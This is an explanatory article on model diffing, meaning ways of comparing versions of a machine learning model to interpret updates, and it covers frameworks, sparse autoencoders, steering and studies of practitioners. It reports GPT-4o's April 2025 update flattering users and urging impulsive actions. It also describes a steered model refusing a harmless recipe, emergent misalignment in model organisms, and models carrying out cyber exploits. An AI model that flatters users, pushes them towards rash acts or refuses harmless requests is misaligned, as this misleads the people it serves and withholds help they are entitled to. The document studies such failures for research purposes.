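# Comparing multiple states of one machine learning model to support interpretation

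## Model states and the basic tools for comparing them

A machine learning model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a large set of numbers that are set during training. Comparing model states means comparing two or more versions of those numbers, such as those from before and after a round of training, to work out how and why the model's behaviour changed. Developers do this to check an update before release, and researchers do it to learn how training shapes a model. The methods come partly from visual analytics, the design of interactive graphics for inspecting data and models, and partly from interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally. Most recent work concerns large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

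### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which OpenAI had not intended. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had aimed to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective.

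The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One change added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that these ratings tend to favour agreeable answers. This comparative explanation accounts for the difference between two versions, not for either one alone. It is also tentative, since OpenAI calls it an early assessment and its post reports no experiment in which engineers removed the thumbs signal, retrained the model and checked whether the flattery persisted.

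No evaluation in OpenAI's release process had measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

### What counts as a model state

The *explAIner* framework (Spinner, Schlegel and colleagues, 2019) defines a model state as one configuration of a trained model, with a given set of parameters. In its terms, retraining moves the model to another state. Changing the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) creates a different model with its own set of possible states.

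Changing a model's prompt does not change its state, as the GPT-4o episode shows. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. This edit left every parameter unchanged. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours, and only this step changed the state. Someone who compared Saturday's answers with those from very early on Monday could have seen a real difference and wrongly attributed it to retraining.

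A random seed is the starting number for a computer's random choices, and it affects both a model's output and its training. Language models usually draw each token at random according to its probability, so one state can give two different answers to the same prompt. During training, the seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in that seed end in different states, but no decision by the developers explains the difference. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a control in which researchers continue training from one saved state under many seeds to separate properties of the training set-up from chance results of a single run.

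Spinner and colleagues write a change of state as a transition function,

$$f: MS_x \to MS_y,$$

where $MS_x$ and $MS_y$ are two model states. Any operation that changes a property of a state qualifies. The April update was one such function, and the rollback was another that ran the opposite way. The framework's other building block is the explainer, a component that takes in model states and returns either an explanation (a chart, a sentence, a simpler stand-in model) or a transition function, meaning a proposed change. A single-model explainer takes one state. A multi-model explainer takes two or more, and its output serves to compare them, to choose between them or to derive a new state from all of them.

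The paper's example pipeline has three states and five explainers:

- Explainer A takes state 1 and three outside resources, and produces a visual explanation that helps someone understand the model or find its faults.
- Explainer B also takes state 1, but it returns a transition function, which leads to state 2.
- Explainer C takes states 1 and 2 and compares them, so that someone can pick the better one.
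- Explainer D uses a comparison of this kind to arrive at a new state, numbered n because the cycle can repeat.
- Explainer E takes state n, along with the quality and performance records gathered on the way, and generates a provenance report: an account of the states and steps behind the result.

In one of the paper's imagined use cases, a researcher has a self-driving-car model that is more than 99% accurate but always fails in certain situations. The researcher uses explainers to trace the failures to birds in the sky, and after several rounds of refinement and comparison the accuracy reaches 99.99%. The refinements vary the architecture as well as the parameters, so by the paper's definition some of them produce different models rather than new states of the same one. This inconsistency would matter in practice because the simplest internal comparisons subtract one network's numbers from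 another's, position by position, which only makes sense when the positions match.

### Training, activations and features

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps so that its outputs score better on some objective. A language model's first and longest round of training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is a further round, usually much smaller. To fine-tune ChatGPT, OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal responses and then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, the responses are scored using reward signals, and an update makes high-scoring ones more likely. The state before a round of fine-tuning is the base model for that round, even if it is already a chatbot.

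Many experiments use a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each chosen parameter matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and an inner width of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The product can be added to $W$, so the result is a new state of the same model. A checkpoint is a state saved during or after training. Pythia, a family of public language models, includes many checkpoints from the middle of training, so anyone can follow how those models developed.

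When a language model reads text, each layer computes a vector of numbers at each token. These vectors are the activations: a model of width 4,096 that reads a five-token prompt produces five vectors of 4,096 numbers at every layer. From the last of them the model computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. If $\ell^v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{\ell^v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell^u}}.$$

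If there were only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. Logits can reveal a change that the text does not show, because a token's logit can rise a lot while the token remains too unlikely to appear. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) gives the example of a model fine-tuned on documents about baking cakes, which may assign a higher probability to "cake" even in unrelated contexts.

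Single entries of an activation are hard to read, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the space of activations that each correspond to one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions without labels. It encodes an activation $h$ as a long list of strengths $z$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $h$ from a dictionary $D$ of directions. Training minimises

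$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises strengths that are large or numerous, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. On text about Paris, a good dictionary might need only a few dozen of its many thousands of features, including one for French cities. But the dictionary is a trained approximation, and Barez and colleagues warn that its features may misrepresent what the model uses.

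That is why interventions matter. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one activation with a reference value, usually from another run, and measures the effect as $M(\text{ordinary run}) - M(\text{patched run})$, where $M$ is some score of the output. Across two states, one could copy a layer's activations from the sycophantic GPT-4o into its predecessor and see whether the older version starts to flatter. Steering changes the activation by a chosen amount in a chosen direction while the model runs:

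$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v.$$

Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B along the direction of a feature for refusing copyright requests. At high strength, the model refused to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This result is evidence that the direction influences refusal, but it does not show that the direction is the whole mechanism, because steering can affect several features at once.

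To test these methods, researchers need cases with a known answer, so they make model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a particular behaviour. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) used a model organism that implicitly assumes its user is female. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) used ten, including models trained on invented facts. Several such experiments involve emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly far outside that material. Kempf and colleagues induced it by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on risky financial advice.

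Such experiments produce more text than people can grade, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a second language model given written grading instructions. Kocher and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify tokens as relevant or irrelevant to a known fine-tuning topic, and averaged the classifications over three random orderings of the list to reduce noise. LLM judges make mistakes, and Kempf and colleagues advise checking any high-stakes finding by hand.

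### The phrase "model diffing" and the software analogy

The programming tool diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of a file. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits the idea of doing the same for neural networks, called model diffing, to OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, in 2018. An early public description appeared in November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, where Hubinger (2019) set out his understanding of Olah's thinking. The aim was to find systematically what differs between models at the level of high-level concepts, and one use was to track a model during training. Some writers now use the term more narrowly; according to a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, it may refer only to changes in internal mechanism from fine-tuning.

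Comparing model states is appealing because it can save labour. As Anthropic puts it, no programmer would audit a million lines of code to approve an update that changed only 50. Models offer the same saving only if the change between states is small, and there is some evidence that it is. Lindsey and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues in which SAEs trained on a base model largely transferred to its fine-tuned versions. The earlier version must also be trustworthy, because a comparison will not reveal a fault that both states share.

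The analogy is weakest in matching parts of one version to parts of the other. Line 200 of a program is still recognisable after an edit elsewhere, but a network's internal directions can all shift together without changing what the network does. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues call this drift and identify it as a source of false alarms in their method. Similarly, if an update renamed every variable in a program, diff would flag nearly every line even though the program ran exactly as before. For this reason, Barez and colleagues treat any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis to test further.

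Anthropic suggests that a diff tool might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before release. But the project behind that suggestion studied only open models, and Anthropic reports that a single comparison can surface thousands of features, few of which may matter. OpenAI launched the model despite a warning from its testers, so a flag in a long list of features might not have stopped the release either.

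### Four things to compare

Subtracting one set of parameters from another is easy, but it produces billions of numbers that nobody can interpret. Researchers compare four other things instead, each of which requires a different level of access to both states. The last column gives hypothetical examples of how the GPT-4o change might have appeared in each.

| What to compare | Access required | Possible sign of sycophancy |
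|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The ability to send prompts and read the replies | More replies praise the user |
| Token scores | Logits for the vocabulary on the same text, and a shared tokenizer (the scheme that cuts text into tokens) | "Brilliant" gains score, even where neither version writes it |
| Activations | The parameters, or a host that exposes internal values; equal layer widths for direct subtraction | Activations shift in a common direction on ordinary requests |
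| Learned features | The same as for activations, plus enough text and computing power to train a dictionary | A feature for praise becomes active more often |

Anyone who has the parameters can make all four comparisons. Outsiders could compare only the outputs of GPT-4o's two versions, and only while both were available. Some methods need more than the two states. For example, the method used by Bricken and colleagues also requires the fine-tuning data, which outsiders rarely have.

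A method that compares features may not have access to the internals of the models it compares. One technique that Kempf and colleagues tested feeds both models' replies to a third language model with an SAE attached, and compares which SAE features become active. This works on closed commercial models, but the features describe how the third model represents the replies, not the internals of the two models under study. Neither this technique nor a purely text-based one detected the model organism that assumes a female user. The model never stated this assumption on the prompts in that experiment, so there was nothing in its replies to detect, though Kempf and colleagues think that access to its internals could plausibly have exposed it.

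## What practitioners look for when they interpret a model

People who build and use models usually want an explanation because they have something to decide. A bank employee must tell a customer why the bank refused a loan, and a data scientist must choose between an old version of a model and a new one. Their needs determine which comparisons are worth making. Most of the evidence about those needs comes from interviews and small experiments, many of them with data scientists who work with data in tables. Each row of such a table is a case, such as a house, and each column is an input variable, such as floor area.

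### Six capabilities, all for one model

Hohman, Head and colleagues (2019), in *Gamut*, interviewed four senior machine learning researchers and five practitioners about the questions a person should be able to ask a model. From the answers and earlier research they drew up six capabilities for interpretability tools, and illustrated each with a model that predicts house prices:

- C1, explaining one prediction: if the model prices a house at $250,000, which of its characteristics contributed to that price?
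- C2, comparing explanations: what distinguishes five houses in one neighbourhood, and their prices?
- C3, counterfactuals: how would the price change with an extra bedroom, or what would have to change to raise it to $300,000?
- C4, nearest neighbours: which other houses have similar characteristics, a similar price or both?
- C5, regions of error: if the model learned mostly from older homes priced between $100,000 and $300,000, can anyone trust its price of $400,000 for a new one?
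- C6, importance of input variables: does it make sense that floor area, year built and location influence the predictions most?

The team then built Gamut, an interactive tool for generalized additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up one contribution from each input variable:

$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_M(x_M).$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the average prediction and each $f_j$ is a curve that can be drawn on a line chart. In one of the paper's examples, two houses have nearly the same predicted price, $190,606 and $188,620. The first house has a quality rating of 8, which adds $22,295, while the second has a rating of 6, which subtracts $14,340. Quality alone creates a difference of $36,635, which the other variables almost entirely offset. Two versions of a model can likewise predict the same price for different reasons.

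Twelve professional data scientists at a large technology company tried Gamut for an hour and a half each. Half of them had only a year's experience with machine learning. For each of two datasets, they spent five minutes on their own hypotheses about the model and then used Gamut to answer about ten prepared questions, which all 12 managed to do. The novices leaned towards explanations of single predictions, more expert participants made more use of the charts of the whole model, and the most expert moved easily between the two. One participant noticed that many small contributions could add up to a sizeable part of a prediction, so a list of the top few variables would have been misleading.

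Some participants interpreted models to improve them, but many did so mainly to learn about their data, and a few wanted to find and remove variables that could identify customers. Participants constantly formed hypotheses as they worked, often to confirm what they already believed. Hohman and colleagues noticed that participants were quick to rationalise an explanation before asking whether it was correct.

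Nearly all participants also used explanations to persuade or inform someone else, usually the people who wanted to deploy the model. One said that "different audiences require different explanations". Another, who often presented reports, said she had to choose what to emphasise and what to play down, but still had to lay everything out. A third wanted to show Gamut to lawyers because of privacy questions. In each case, an explanation has to leave things out or risk being too much to take in.

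None of the six capabilities compares two models. C2 compares several houses under one model, and C3 compares a house with an altered copy of itself, again under one model. Hohman and colleagues mention comparing models only as future work, in which someone could lay two models' curves for the same variable over each other. With GAMs this would work neatly, because the difference between an old and a new price splits exactly into one term per variable:

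$$\hat{y}_{\text{new}} - \hat{y}_{\text{old}} = (\beta_0' - \beta_0) + \sum_j \left( f_j'(x_j) - f_j(x_j) \right).$$

A visible difference between the curves of an original and a retrained model can be harmless. Floor area and number of rooms tend to rise together, so the retrained model could attribute more of the price to one and less to the other, yet still predict nearly the same prices.

### Comparison as everyday work

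People in industry often compare models. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners at 20 companies, in fields that included banking, healthcare and transport. It divides the people involved into three roles, and one person may hold more than one. Builders design, test and install models. Breakers, who include domain experts, product managers and auditors, know the subject well enough to find faults. Consumers, such as doctors and loan officers, act on the results.

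Interpretation starts before a model exists, when builders and breakers agree on input variables that make sense to both. In heavily regulated industries, some builders and auditors also write a document explaining why the chosen variables pose no legal risk. Builders then train and test candidate models, and comparing these candidates was one of the most frequent tasks interviewees described. They had to understand an evolving set of models, often including the one already in use. After deployment, they monitored the model, traced its faults and compared it with any proposed replacement. One interviewee's team generally ran both versions on the same datasets, which a fair comparison requires.

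Practitioners made these comparisons without an established method or a common set of tools. Hong and colleagues found that existing interpretability tools gave little or no support for them, though they named Manifold, a visual analytics system, as a notable exception. Most model-diffing methods for language models came later.

Several of the interviews show how a comparison can go wrong. One data scientist had used LIME, which explains a prediction by varying the input slightly and fitting a simple model to the resulting predictions. He found it "highly volatile", with very different explanations depending on the random seed. If someone runs LIME once on each of two versions of a model, some of the difference between the explanations may be noise from LIME itself. Running it repeatedly on a single version would show how large that noise is.

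A fault may also lie outside the model. Another interviewee described asking a colleague to check a model's parameters before integration, and being told to reuse the ones from last time. When something then failed, it was hard to tell whether the model or the surrounding software had caused it. The edit to GPT-4o's system prompt created the same ambiguity.

Explanations built trust between colleagues as well as trust in models. One interviewee spent years giving auditors and legal teams the plots they needed, which gained him more freedom in choosing models. Another offered users guarantees, for instance that a higher grade or law-school test score would never count against an applicant. Such a guarantee is useful for updates because a team can retest it on every new version. Hong and colleagues spoke mostly to data scientists, so breakers and consumers might describe their needs differently.

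### How people misread the tools

Even experienced people can misread an explanation. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested data scientists on two widely used tools: InterpretML, which draws the curves of a GAM, and SHAP, which divides the credit for a single prediction among the input variables.

SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. Suppose a model predicts a house price of $200,000 when given no information about the house, $240,000 when given only its size, $210,000 when given only its quality, and $260,000 when given both. Size adds $40,000 if it comes first and $50,000 if it comes after quality, so its Shapley value is the average, $45,000. Quality's value, calculated the same way, is $15,000, and the two values add up to the full $60,000 increase.

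The researchers first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into an exercise for 11 others. The exercise used a model that predicted, from 1994 US census data, whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in the predictions at age 38.

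Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One of the others said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one participant noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three names. On average, participants spotted 2.5 of the six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

A survey of 197 data scientists then used the same data and tools. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two types of chart. About half did not understand the charts at all. Some participants saw false charts, relabeled so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants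 rated it ready to some degree. Those who had more experience, and those who read the charts more accurately, gave lower ratings.

Nobody in the survey faced the consequences of deployment, so the figures may overstate how careless people are at work. The misreadings are harder to excuse because participants had a tutorial available. They did better with the GAM charts than with SHAP, although the two tools explained different models.

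Comparing the model with a second version might expose some of these faults. If an earlier version was trained before someone filled in the missing ages, the spike at 38 would stand out as a change. But if both versions were trained on the altered data, the spike would appear in both and might look normal.

### The person as well as the explanation

Interpretability researchers often respond to such results by designing better explanations. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, argue that this will always fall short because what people understand also depends on who they are and the situation they are in. They draw on organisational theorist Karl Weick's work on sensemaking, the process by which people fit surprising events into frameworks they already have.

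Weick described seven properties of sensemaking, and the paper turns each into a claim about explanations. People favour explanations that support their identity. Their social setting affects how well an explanation works. They understand less if they see an explanation before they have thought about the prediction themselves. The order in which they see explanations, the parts that a display highlights, and the emotions that an interruption stirs all affect what they understand. Once people have a plausible explanation, they tend not to look for an accurate one.

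The last claim matters most for comparing versions. The paper describes a hypothetical radiologist using a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with a map of the areas that influenced each prediction. The map highlights parts of the lungs, which looks sensible, but it also highlights marks near the edges that reflect how the X-ray was taken. The radiologist might decide that the patient had coughed and moved, and never discover that the model relies on an irrelevant clue. An engineer who knows what an update was meant to do is in a similar position, because they already have a plausible explanation for any differences they find.

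The paper illustrates these hypotheses with invented scenarios but does not test them. They are consistent with practice at one healthcare organisation in Hong and colleagues' study, where a human always read a case before seeing the computer's recommendation, to avoid bias. But participants in the Gamut study also began with their own hypotheses, and many still rationalised what the tool showed them, so thinking first may help but not be enough.

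The paper's remedies come from organisations that avoid disasters in risky work, such as air traffic control. A tool could show cases with similar inputs but different predictions, or list the least important variables instead of the most important. People with different roles could also review a result separately before discussing it. All of these would slow a review down, which is part of their purpose.

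### How far this carries over to language models

The experiments with Gamut, InterpretML and SHAP all used tabular data. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that findings from general machine learning do not transfer directly to language. They interviewed 15 specialists, ten from industry and five from universities, between December 2023 and September 2024. SHAP and LIME were still the most common methods, used by eight and seven of them. Eleven of the 15 said their methods did not meet their goals. They wanted explanations that were faithful to the model and easy to understand, but many struggled to judge whether an explanation was good.

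Most of these specialists were explaining classifiers, which sort text into categories such as hate speech. The same methods take a great deal of computation on large language models. Calculating exact Shapley values for a 20-word prompt requires the model's output for every subset of the words, or about a million runs ($2^{20}$). Approximations need far fewer runs, but each one still uses a very large model. A chatbot's reply also contains many predicted tokens to explain, whereas a price model returns one number.

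Some of the capabilities Gamut lists carry over to language models better than others. Counterfactuals carry over well, since anyone can reword a prompt and see how the reply changes. Finding nearest neighbours requires some measure of how similar texts are. Ranking input variables makes little sense for free text, which has no fixed set of variables to rank. Learned features can partly replace them, but researchers have to find and label these features first, and the labels may be wrong.

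The findings about people probably carry over better, because they do not depend on the type of data. The risk may be greater with language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Position* that generative models can produce explanations that sound coherent but do not reflect how the model behaves. For example, someone who asks two versions of a chatbot why they answered differently could get two fluent replies unrelated to the real cause.

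Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The respondents' main goals were to find patterns in data and to increase trust (20 each), followed by debugging (18). Only three mentioned complying with regulations. When choosing a method, 18 were influenced by its ease of use and 16 by its popularity, while ten cited the rigorous research behind it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not tested whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed that they were.

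Even so, 26 of the 34 said that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. This more favourable result does not necessarily contradict the earlier interviews, in which 11 specialists were dissatisfied, because the questions were different and a method can help someone without fully meeting their needs. People who found explanations useful may also have been more willing to answer the survey. The 2020 experiments also show that enthusiasm for a tool is weak evidence that someone has understood it.

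Research has not concentrated on these problems. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method and 11% as including a study with users. The researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked. They suggest future work on comparing models that predict equally well but reason differently. Six years earlier, builders interviewed by Hong and colleagues had already asked for better ways to compare models.

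### Explanations that change a decision

One proposed remedy is to judge interpretability research by what people can do with it. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call work actionable if its findings guide actions with a goal beyond interpretability. They define an action as a decision that a person would not otherwise have made. They assess proposals by how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested whether it works.

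The right output depends on who has to act on it. A developer may need the training examples behind a fault, an engineer may need an explanation of an error in one application, and a policymaker may need a summary of the whole system. Orgad and colleagues also want researchers to test their methods against ordinary alternatives. If a developer can correct a behaviour just as well by rewriting the prompt, a detailed account of the model's internals adds little for that purpose. Orgad and colleagues cite the AxBench benchmark, where prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do.

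By this standard, a comparison that led OpenAI to delay its April 2025 update would have been actionable, but a long list of changed features that nobody read would not. The definition is harder to apply when a comparison finds no problems and the team releases the update as planned. The comparison hasn't changed any decision, but it has given the team better grounds for the release. Orgad and colleagues partly allow for this by counting better-calibrated trust as a practical benefit.

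Other researchers object to the standard itself. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody can yet predict which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value and do not require immediate applications from every study. But usefulness is the more pressing test for a team with an update to release.

### What to ask about two versions

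Practitioners comparing versions of a model need to know what changed, for which inputs, why, and whether to release the new version. Each question requires different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

To find out what changed, the team can run both versions on the same inputs under the same conditions and compare the results. This gives them a description of the change, for example that the new version of a house-price model gives higher prices on average. The quality of the description depends on the choice of inputs and measurements, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery.

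Checking which inputs are affected can reveal changes that an average hides. Suppose a new version makes 40 errors on 1,000 cases, where the old one made 50. It may have corrected 25 old errors and introduced 15 new ones. Whether the new version is better depends on which 15 they are, and breakers are most useful for judging this. A physician in Hong and colleagues' study wanted above all to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critically ill patient, so a better average would not have reassured him.

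The reason for a change is harder to establish. A change in predicted house prices might come from new training data, a different training method or an error in the software that supplies the inputs. A chart that highlights the year of construction may suggest where to look, but a plausible reading of a chart isn't enough to establish the cause, as shown by the people who saw a spike at age 38 and called it sensible. To support a causal claim, someone has to alter the suspected cause and see whether the difference disappears.

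The decision to release a model depends on the evidence, the consequences of being wrong, and the effect on people outside the team. One of Hong and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that others may have put a model to some new use, so a builder must check that an update doesn't break anything for them. A team can sometimes decide without knowing the cause of a problem. For example, OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o before it had a settled explanation for the updated version's flattery, but it needed that explanation to avoid repeating the mistake in the next update.

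## What an explanation of a change must establish

To avoid repeating a mistake such as GPT-4o's flattery, a team has to explain why the model changed. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that existing methods mostly explain how one version works or how two versions differ, rather than why the model changed. Their position paper consists mainly of definitions and standards, with some experiments as illustrations.

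### When a difference counts as a shift

Before anyone explains a change, they have to establish that there was one. Ciaperoni and colleagues start with a series of versions $M_0, \dots, M_T$, in which some intervention, such as a round of fine-tuning, turns each version into the next. They choose a behaviour and a metric $B$ that gives every version a score for it. The change at step $t$ is

$$\Delta B(M_t) = B(M_t) - B(M_{t-1}),$$

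and it counts as a behavioural shift if

$$|\Delta B(M_t)| > \varepsilon_B.$$

The threshold $\varepsilon_B$ depends on the metric and on what people use the model for.

Their invented example is a language model that gives medical advice. The behaviour is advising users to get immediate help when their symptoms call for it, and $B$ is the percentage of urgent prompts on which the model does so. The original version scores 85%. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises the score to 90%, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the 70-point fall counts as a shift.

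That last step changes only the prompt. Ciaperoni and colleagues count prompts as interventions and call each resulting version a checkpoint. Under Spinner and colleagues' definition, the second and third versions are one model state used in two ways. The formula works in both cases, but the explanation can't be the same because no parameter changed between 90% and 20%.

The formula compares each version only with the one before it, so it can miss a slow decline. Five updates that each lower the score by 8 points would take the model from 90% to 50% without registering as a shift. A fixed threshold also does not account for chance. On 20 prompts, a 15-point change means a different result on only three prompts, which another random seed might produce, while on 2,000 prompts it means a different result on 300. A team therefore needs a test of statistical significance as well as a threshold,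 and Ciaperoni and colleagues use both in their main experiment. The formula also cannot detect a shift in a behaviour that nobody measures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release.

### Explaining a state, a difference and a change

To explain the fall to 20%, someone could apply an attribution method to the latest version, scoring each word of a prompt by its contribution to the reply. Words such as "mild" and "wait" might score highly when the model advises against urgent care. These scores explain one version of the model by identifying the words that influence its replies now.

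They could then score the same prompts with the previous version and subtract one set of scores from the other. The difference might show that "mild" gained influence and "chest pain" lost some. This comparison of two explanations is more informative, but it doesn't establish that the shift in influence caused the missed emergencies, or that the new prompt caused either.

An explanation of the change has to make both connections. Ciaperoni and colleagues write it as

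$$e_\Delta = \Phi_\Delta(M_{\text{pre}}, M_{\text{post}}, I),$$

where $M_{\text{pre}}$ and $M_{\text{post}}$ are the versions before and after the shift, $I$ is the intervention between them and $\Phi_\Delta$ is the method that produces the explanation. In Spinner and colleagues' terms this is a multi-model explainer with an extra input. For the medical example, the explanation might be that step-by-step reasoning leads the model to list harmless causes first and settle on one of them. Someone could test this by asking the model to reason through the dangerous causes first. If urgent advice stayed at 20%, the explanation would probably be wrong.

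The paper separates the last two kinds of account less clearly than its title suggests. Its sample explanation of the fall is a list of words that gained or lost influence, which is what subtraction produces. Ciaperoni and colleagues accept this as the simplest kind of comparative explanation, provided someone validates it against the measured shift under matched conditions. So the same list could be a mere difference or part of an explanation, depending on what checks the team has run.

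### Why one state is not enough

The main argument for comparing states at all is that a single state leaves the origin of its behaviour underdetermined. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An explanation of one state identifies patterns that drive that state's behaviour.
2. Any such pattern might have existed in the earlier state, or the update might have introduced it.
3. Nothing in the later state alone settles which of these happened.
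4. So an explanation of the later state alone cannot attribute the pattern to the update.

Premise 1 assumes that the explanation is accurate. It may not be, but a more accurate explanation would not fix the single-state approach. Premise 2 is hard to dispute. Premise 3 is slightly too strong, because someone who knows a model's training history can sometimes tell when a pattern arose without examining the earlier state. If the pretraining data ended in January and the model can describe an election held in March, it must have learned about the election after pretraining. But this is still a comparison that uses the training records in place of the earlier state.

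The problem is worse for patterns that an update weakens or removes, because a list of the most active patterns in the new state will tend to omit them. This happened in Ciaperoni and colleagues' experiment on medical fine-tuning.

Even when both models are available, comparing them may not show where a difference came from. When Anthropic compared open models from different companies, it found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controls pro-government censorship and that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lacks. Suppressing the feature made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which is good evidence of what the feature does. But Anthropic points out that the method cannot determine whether the developers intended the behaviour or it came indirectly from the training data.

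### Is a change easier to understand than a whole model?

A separate argument holds that comparing two states may be easier than fully understanding one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put it cautiously, and their reasoning has four steps:

1. Fine-tuning typically uses far less computing power than pretraining.
2. Its changes to the model should therefore be limited in scope.
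3. Limited changes are easier to interpret than a whole model.
4. So model diffing could be more tractable than analysing the whole model.

Two leading laboratories have given less priority to the alternative, a full analysis of one model. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months. It did so partly because of a concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and partly because models had begun to misbehave in ways that needed investigation, including cyber exploits against real systems. These reasons favour methods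 that give useful answers soon, but they don't show that comparing two states is easier than analysing one. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains.

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. His evidence includes InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the hypothesis is right, understanding whole models is more feasible than the tractability argument implies,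 though comparing models would presumably become easier too.

The first premise describes typical practice and could stop being true. A developer could spend as much on later rounds of training as on pretraining, and the argument weakens as the later rounds' share of spending grows.

 

The second premise is more doubtful, because the size of a cause does not reliably indicate how broad its effects will be. Emergent misalignment is one example. Even an intervention that changes no parameters can alter behaviour on unrelated subjects. Ciaperoni and colleagues gave Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, a prompt with ten worked examples of tasks such as debugging code and planning projects. None of the examples was medical, yet the model's answers to medical questions contained about one more cautionary expression, such as "not medical advice", for every two replies.

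A weaker version of the premise, that fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built, has more support. Minder and colleagues describe this as a hypothesis that still lacks conclusive evidence. More recently, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned model organisms with the same neuron in the base model and concluded that fine-tuning reuses the neurons' existing functions. This makes a change easier to state, for example as "this neuron now fires more often". But understanding the change still requires knowing what the neuron did before, so part of the problem of explaining the whole model remains.

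The third premise does not always hold, because a limited change can still produce a long list of differences. Anthropic's comparisons flagged thousands of candidate features, of which it validated several. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a standard method that returned 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat version. Most of them were artefacts of the method. The tractability argument is a reasonable basis for trying a comparison first, but it does not guarantee a result short enough to read.

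### Ten requirements

Ciaperoni and colleagues propose ten desiderata for comparative explanations, in four groups. The medical chatbot can illustrate all of them.

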